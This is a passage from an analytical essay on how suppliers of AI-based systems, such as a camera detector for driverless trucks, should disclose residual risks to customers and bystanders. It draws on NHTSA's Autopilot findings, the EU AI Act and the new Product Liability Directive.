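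*The 2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. Only four had their own system card, a report on how the developer tested that particular system. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the agents.

All of these studies record whether information is present, which is easier to score than whether a customer could act on it. A vague statement such as "Performance may degrade in poor weather" might well earn a point for disclosing limitations. Even a long and candid system card can't replace a residual-risk statement, because it covers the general model. A hospital using such a model to summarise German discharge letters needs to know how often the summaries omit a drug allergy. The firm that built the summarising tool has to measure that, since the model's developer has probably never tested it.

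### Objections to full disclosure

Disclosing a system's weaknesses can help attackers where somebody wants the system to fail. If the yard supplier publishes that reflective capes hide people from its cameras, and a warehouse uses the same model to detect intruders, burglars can wear the capes to avoid detection. But the warehouse owner also needs this information to know to add a motion sensor. The supplier can usually separate what the customer needs from what only an attacker could use. For example, it can say that the camera can miss people in reflective clothing and advise adding a second type of sensor, without revealing which pattern works best. It can also tell customers in confidence, since the LNE requirements concern communication with clients, not the public, and Article 13 likewise addresses deployers.

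Secrecy is easier to justify when the customer can do nothing with the information. If a certain sticker makes the detector ignore a person and only a new model will help, the supplier could reasonably withhold the details for the few weeks it needs to prepare an update. It should still tell customers that a weakness exists, so that they can decide whether to keep the trucks running until then. Secrecy offers no protection against darkness, rain and snow, which can cause failures whether or not anyone knows about the weakness, and most entries in a residual-risk statement concern conditions like these.

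A supplier can tell customers how its system behaves without giving away trade secrets. The statement need not include training data, model design or a list of test sites, from which competitors could learn a good deal. It describes behaviour that any customer could observe over a few nights with a dummy and a light meter. The supplier can write that it tested at "two yards" without naming them. CEN-CENELEC notes that the technical documentation required by Article 11 of the AI Act is not part of the accompanying documentation, so a supplier can keep its methods in the technical file, which authorities can access, and give customers the results.

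Some results are still commercially sensitive. A table showing a 30 per cent miss rate at 10 lux would help a rival's sales team, especially if the rival has tested less. A supplier can't remove this disadvantage alone, but buyers could reduce it by asking every bidder for results at the same light levels, so that a missing result looks worse than a poor one.

**Full disclosure can overwhelm the reader.** An analysis with 80 hazards and ten conditions for each would produce 800 entries, and a customer could easily miss the one about lamp failures. Article 13 requires information to be both concise and complete, which is hard to achieve with so many entries. European device manufacturers face the same problem when they have to disclose *any* residual risk.

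The usual answer is to put the largest risks on the first page and the full table behind it. This works for most readers, but the supplier decides which risks are large, and does so for an average yard. Snow would not appear on the first page for a detector sold mainly in Spain. The Norwegian operator needs to be able to search the table by condition and find "snow: not tested" with a date. BSI's *Updated guidance on implementing risk management for medical devices* describes the purpose of disclosure as promoting awareness of risk. By that standard, a searchable file of 800 entries is better than a printed manual with the same entries, and a first page that the operator can sort by its own conditions is better still.

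## What telling the customer does to the risk and to responsibility

A residual-risk statement changes nothing in the yard until somebody acts on it. Anyone who counts disclosure as a safety measure is assuming that, when a lamp fails, all of the following are true:

1. The warning has reached the people who run the yard.
2. They have understood it.
3. Somebody on site can recognise the condition.
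4. That person has time to stop the trucks.
5. That person does stop them.

If any one of these is false, the trucks keep driving in the dark, just as they would if the supplier had disclosed nothing. Even if each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

### What happened with Tesla's Autopilot

Some of the fullest public evidence on these steps comes from cars. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. From August 2021 to April 2024, the American regulator NHTSA investigated crashes involving Autopilot.

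Tesla's owner's manual warned of possible limitations on roads other than limited-access highways and in rain, snow or ice. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) reports that driving in such conditions appeared to be the main factor in about a quarter of 106 crashes. The figure does not separate drivers who never opened the manual from those who read the warning and carried on anyway.

Drivers may also have misunderstood what they had bought. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA argues that the name "Autopilot" suggests a car that drives itself and may lead people to trust it too much, whereas other makers use words such as "assist" or "team". This is the agency's judgement, not an experimental result, but it seems plausible because drivers see the product's name every day and may never see page 90 of the manual.

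Recognising the condition can be hard even for an attentive person. In 145 of the 467 crashes that the agency sorted by type, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example on a wet surface. A driver can see rain but can't easily judge how much grip is left, and once these cars began to slide they left their lane almost immediately. Guards in the yard have a similar difficulty because human eyes adapt to dim light. After an hour outside, a guard can't reliably tell 15 lux from 20, so the instruction needs a light meter or a beacon.

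Where a car hit something in front of it, the driver had usually had time to react. NHTSA could measure this in 109 crashes.

| Time for which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Even so, in 82 per cent of 135 crashes, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Tesla's check on attention did not prevent this, since it measured whether drivers had their hands on the wheel rather than whether they were paying attention. In eleven collisions at scenes where emergency or road-maintenance vehicles had stopped, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as the car required, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. A signed cleaning log in the yard has the same weakness, because a signature does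 not show that the lens is clean.

These percentages come only from crashes. They leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time, so they don't measure how often people ignore warnings, and the true share could be small. But in most of the crashes NHTSA could measure, the driver had time to act and did not use it.

The car's design probably contributed. Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, resisted drivers' attempts to correct the steering and then switched itself off, while other makers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA considered Tesla an outlier because it combined a permissive system with weak checks on the driver. The agency did not base this judgment on crash rates, because companies learn of crashes in different ways. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) concluded that this mismatch created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system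 could do, and that this led to foreseeable misuse.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for an update meant to make the warnings more effective. Five months later, NHTSA's investigators could not find a difference between the warnings before and after the update, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. By then the agency had received more than 20 reports of crashes in updated cars, according to The Washington Times (2024). We can infer little about the crash rate from that count without knowing how far the updated cars had been driven.

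Disclosure is more promising for a logistics firm than for a driver, because the firm has weeks to install lamps and can make one person responsible for checking them. The Autopilot evidence applies more directly to the guard who has to notice a dead lamp at night after months without a failure. Instructions that an organisation can carry out once, such as fitting a switch that stops the trucks when the lamps lose power, should therefore work better than instructions that depend on constant attention.

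Organisations can fail differently, by understanding the message about risk but assuming it is addressed to someone else. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, describes a consultant's work with customers of high-risk systems and gives "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception. This is one practitioner's experience, not a survey.

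A warning can add risk. *Guide pratique sur la notion d'IA* (2025), from UNM, the French standards body for mechanical engineering, considers a learned system that sounds an alarm when a construction vehicle is about to cross someone's path. The driver may come to rely on the alarm and pay less attention. UNM therefore advises repeating the risk analysis with the alarm included, because relying on it may be a new form of foreseeable misuse. The same could happen with a beacon that flashes below 20 lux. Staff may come to assume that no flash means no danger, although the detector also misses people in good light.

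### What compliance is worth in the yard

Suppose the supplier asks the yard to stop the trucks and keep people out wherever a lamp has failed, and expects this rule to cut encounters outside the domain from 1 per cent of all encounters to 0.2 per cent. Before any improvement to the detector, those encounters account for 0.0002 of the 0.000394 misses per encounter. The rule would reduce their contribution to 0.00004 and the total to 0.000234. If the yard achieves only half the expected cut, 0.6 per cent of encounters would still take place outside the domain and the total would be 0.000314.

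These figures are per original encounter, so an encounter that the rule prevents still counts as one without a miss. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with the retrained model and the better monitor.

| Share of the planned cut achieved | Original detector and monitor | Retrained model, better monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000394 | 0.000194 |
| Half | 0.000314 | 0.000174 |
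| All | 0.000234 | 0.000154 |

The supplier's limit of 0.00002 injuries an hour corresponds to 0.0002 misses per encounter. With the original detector, the yard can't reach that limit even by following the site rule exactly as planned, because it would have to prevent 97 per cent of the encounters outside the domain. With the improved detector and monitor, the estimate is below the limit even if everyone ignores the rule. The better monitor alone reduces the original total to 0.000244, and the rule alone does better only if the yard achieves at least 94 per cent of the planned cut.

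Complete compliance reduces misses by 0.00016 per encounter with the original detector and by only 0.00004 with the improved one. Improving the detector therefore makes it less important whether the guard notices the lamp.

A supplier that wants to count the rule as a risk reduction can measure its effect. The light logs record how long the trucks kept running below 20 lux, and with a few months of logs from several yards the supplier could check whether 0.2 or 0.6 per cent is closer to the truth. Until the supplier has done this, it would be more honest to publish both estimates, with and without the rule.

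### Why safety law puts information last

ISO 12100, the basic standard on machinery safety, ranks measures in the same order as ISO 14971 does for medical devices: safer design, then guards and other protective devices, and finally information for users. The EU Machinery Regulation follows this order too. Article 9(5) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, also puts design first, but its order is less strict at the end because the supplier must provide the information required by Article 13 however good the design is.

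There are good reasons for the ranking. A redesigned detector works in every yard and on every shift, and it protects visitors who have never heard of it. An instruction can be lost when staff leave, mistranslated, or overlooked in busy periods such as the week before Christmas. A warning also costs the supplier less than fixing the product, so without the ranking the supplier would always be tempted to write warnings instead.

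The same detector can rank differently depending on what it controls. If it brakes the truck, it is a protective measure. If it only sounds an alarm, as in UNM's construction vehicle, ISO 12100 classes it as information for use, and UNM does not consider it a safety function. UNM also knew of no learned system performing a safety function that had been validated by established methods. A machine builder could therefore avoid a difficult validation by replacing automatic braking with an alarm, which would make the product easier to approve but leave the person in its path to avoid the collision.

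The medical-device industry had a dispute over whether safety information reduces risk. ISO 14971 had long counted it as a way of controlling risk. But the European device directive then in force only required manufacturers to inform users of the risks that remained, and the 2012 European edition of the standard concluded that manufacturers should not count such information as reducing risk. Read literally, this meant that telling users to sterilise a surgical tool did not make patients safer. Certifiers and manufacturers largely avoided the problem by counting instructions as risk control but not the disclosure of residual risk. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 lists safety information and training as the third kind of risk-control measure.

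The strict reading was wrong about sterilising tools, but it addressed a real abuse: a manufacturer could lower the stated risk just by adding a sentence to the manual. Counting instructions only to the extent that evidence shows people follow them deals with both problems. Under that rule, the yard's supplier could claim 0.000314 if the logs showed half compliance. It could claim no reduction in risk for stating that the detector misses one person in 1,000 near its limits.

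Despite the ranking, a supplier should not underrate the customer's ability to reduce risk, because the customer controls the site, the staffing and the number of people near the trucks. If the customer builds separate walkways that remove half of all encounters in every zone, the original total falls from 0.000394 to 0.000197 misses per original encounter. That is better than the site rule achieves with perfect compliance, and almost the same as the supplier's retraining and new monitor achieve together. Unlike a warning about darkness, the walkways also reduce misses in good light.

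When a customer fences off a walkway because the supplier said it was necessary, the fence counts as a physical safeguard, like a guard on a machine, and not as information. The ranking depends on the kind of measure, regardless of who takes it or pays for it. Disclosure is probably most useful when it leads a customer to change the site physically.

### Passing on information, control and liability

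Suppliers and lawyers use "passing on risk" to describe the transfer of three different things: information, control and liability. A supplier passes on information when it tells the customer the miss rate at 15 lux. It passes on control when it gives the customer a switch that stops the trucks, or the authority to decide which shifts they run on. It passes on liability when the customer has to pay for an injury.

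Liability, information and control can pass from supplier to customer separately. A contract might make the yard responsible for any injury below 20 lux, although the truck gives the yard no light reading. The yard would then be liable without having the information it needs to avoid the injury. A supplier that can change the trucks' top speed by remote update also keeps some control for years after the sale. Moving liability to a party that has neither the information nor the control is unlikely to make anyone safer.

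The AI Act gives customers of high-risk systems duties of their own. Since most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, recruitment software is a better example than the truck. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer that uses a program to rank job applications must:

- follow the instructions for use;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
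- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the program and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

If the employer has reason to think that the program may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the supplier or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the program. One such reason would be that the program rarely selects anyone over 55. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, these duties start on the same dates as the supplier's.

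The customer's duties depend heavily on what the supplier wrote, because the employer monitors the program "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the supplier warns that the program is unreliable for applications translated from another language, the employer has something definite to check, whereas a warning only that "results may vary" leaves it almost nothing. Vague instructions therefore make the customer's duties vague, and the supplier and the customer may each believe that the other is dealing with the problem.

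### When the customer becomes the supplier

A customer can take over the supplier's duties without intending to. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the customer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would be doing the last of these, and would then have to manage the risks of a model it did not build, including judging the residual risk.

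The original supplier stops being the legal supplier of that particular system but still has to help the new one. Since the 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes technical documentation, access for testing and, where relevant, information about "known limitations and failure modes". This last item is close to what the new supplier most needs from a final risk analysis.

But the duty to cooperate does not apply if the original supplier clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of service can therefore keep the information from an employer that ignores that restriction. The exception has a reasonable basis, because a chatbot's developer can't prepare documents for every use it has ruled out. Still, the employer then has to find failures that the developer may already know about, and applicants bear the consequences of any it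 misses.

When one company supplies a part for another's high-risk system, Article 25 requires them to agree in writing on the information and access the buyer needs to comply. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, observes that real supply chains are often much more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act suggest. A recruitment program might combine one company's language model, another's document reader and a third's hosting, and the employer may have a contract with only one of the three.

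Contracts also settle who bears financial losses. In an example from ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. Two companies can largely divide such losses as they like, but they can't sign away the rights of a person who gets hurt.

### What a warning does to product liability

The person in front of the truck usually hasn't signed any contract with its maker. In the EU, that person can claim under national laws based on the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. The directive expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. A truck sold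 before then stays under the 1985 directive.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the national laws, and many have been slow. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an alert by the international law firm Reed Smith. Austria had only a ministerial draft when its public consultation closed on 12 November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

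Giving customers a candid list of weaknesses generally won't protect a supplier from claims. According to recital 31 of the text published by the Council of the EU, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The test is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, not what one customer read in a manual.

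Warnings still matter, because Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including labelling, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. If a yard switched off all its lamps for a month to save electricity, a clear limit of 20 lux would presumably help the supplier. It would help much less if one lamp failed for ten minutes, because any supplier can foresee that. Under the directive, failing to prevent damage also counts against a product meant to prevent it. The directive's example is a smoke alarm, and the yard detector is the same kind of product. That doesn't make every missed person proof of a defect. No court has applied the new rules yet, so nobody knows whether one miss in 10,000 encounters is a defect or what people should expect from a camera.

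The directive limits how far a supplier can reduce its liability by blaming the customer. A manager might tape over the light sensor, and a truck might then hit a visiting lorry driver. If the truck was defective, for example because anyone could disable its monitor with tape, the manager's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the driver. The driver's own carelessness, such as ignoring the sign and walking into an unlit area, can reduce it.

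Suppose a court awards this driver 200,000 euros. The driver can claim the whole sum from the truck maker, or from the detector's supplier if the detector was defective and made the truck defective. If the truck maker pays, it may recover some or all of the money from the supplier under national law, or from the yard if their contract allows it. If the yard is bankrupt by then, the truck maker bears the loss. The contract decides who finally pays, but it can't limit what the driver receives. The contract matters much more for a crushed trailer, because the directive excludes damage to property used only for business.

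The final risk analysis may become evidence. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose them, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The driver's lawyer would want to see a table that records a 30 per cent miss rate at 10 lux.

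The directive still gives suppliers little reason to test less or write less down. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the manufacturer knew, so a supplier that never tested in snow can't use it when an ordinary winter trial would have revealed the problem. Some countries restrict the defence further, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether. A supplier that tests, discloses and improves its detector creates more records that could be used against it than one that does none of these things, but it should also face fewer claims from injured people.

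Even the new directive covers only death, injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A qualified applicant who is denied a job because of a biased program cannot use it to claim for the lost job and has to rely on other law, such as rules against discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over reviving it. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. But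 the Act regulates how suppliers and customers behave, and a fine for breaking it does not compensate the applicant.

### When the supplier operates the system itself

Waymo develops its driving system and runs the taxis, so it has no customer to inform. A similar company in Europe would be both supplier and deployer under the AI Act, because the Act's definition of a supplier includes companies that put a system into service under their own name. It would also count as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, which expressly includes those who make a product for their own use, and it would have no customer to whom liability could shift.

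This has advantages for safety. Waymo took its cars off freeways in November 2026 without first having to persuade hundreds of operators to read a bulletin. It also has its own fleet's records, whereas the yard detector's supplier has to ask each customer for its light logs.

When the same company writes the analysis and runs the service, no outside reader has a reason to object. A logistics firm that finds "snow: not tested" in a statement can refuse to buy, but within a single company the only person who reads that line may be a colleague with a launch date to meet. The company can partly replace the customer by requiring its operations department to formally accept or reject the analysis, as a buyer would. Hussain and colleagues describe a related precedent in railways, where specialist teams independent of the designers carry out safety analyses. An internal team still has the same chief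 executive as the engineers, so it can't fully replace a buyer who is free to refuse the system.

A company that operates its own system could also send its residual-risk statement to people who control the conditions in which the system fails. Road authorities and construction firms would be the recipients in the case of Waymo's cars and closed lanes. A contractor who knows that the cars can misread a row of cones could report closures earlier or park a heavy vehicle across the entrance to the closed lane. NHTSA's recall reports make some of this information public, but only after something has gone wrong.

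### The person nobody tells

The people most exposed to these systems are often neither suppliers nor customers. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make decisions about people, such as job applicants, must tell those people that the system is involved. Neither duty includes telling them how often the system fails.

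The visiting lorry driver belongs to neither group, because the driver is not an employee of the yard or the subject of a decision in the usual sense. The same is true of a pedestrian beside a robotaxi. A sign at the yard gate can help if the driver can read it and has another way to reach the toilets, but there is no equivalent place to put a sign for the pedestrian.

The wording of an instruction can make up for some of this. "Stop the trucks when the lamps are off" protects even people who have not heard the instruction, such as a new visitor who cannot read the sign, while "Keep out when the lamps are off" protects only those who have. Where bystanders are likely, the supplier should therefore address its instructions to whoever can stop the machine.

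Telling bystanders about a risk also doesn't mean they have accepted it. The logistics firm gets cheaper transport in return for accepting the remaining danger, and it can cancel the contract. The lorry driver gets nothing from the driverless trucks and may lose a delivery by refusing to enter. A road worker who learns that robotaxis sometimes drive into closed lanes has even less choice, because the job has to be done in those lanes. The worker can ask for heavier barriers, but somebody else decides whether to pay for them.
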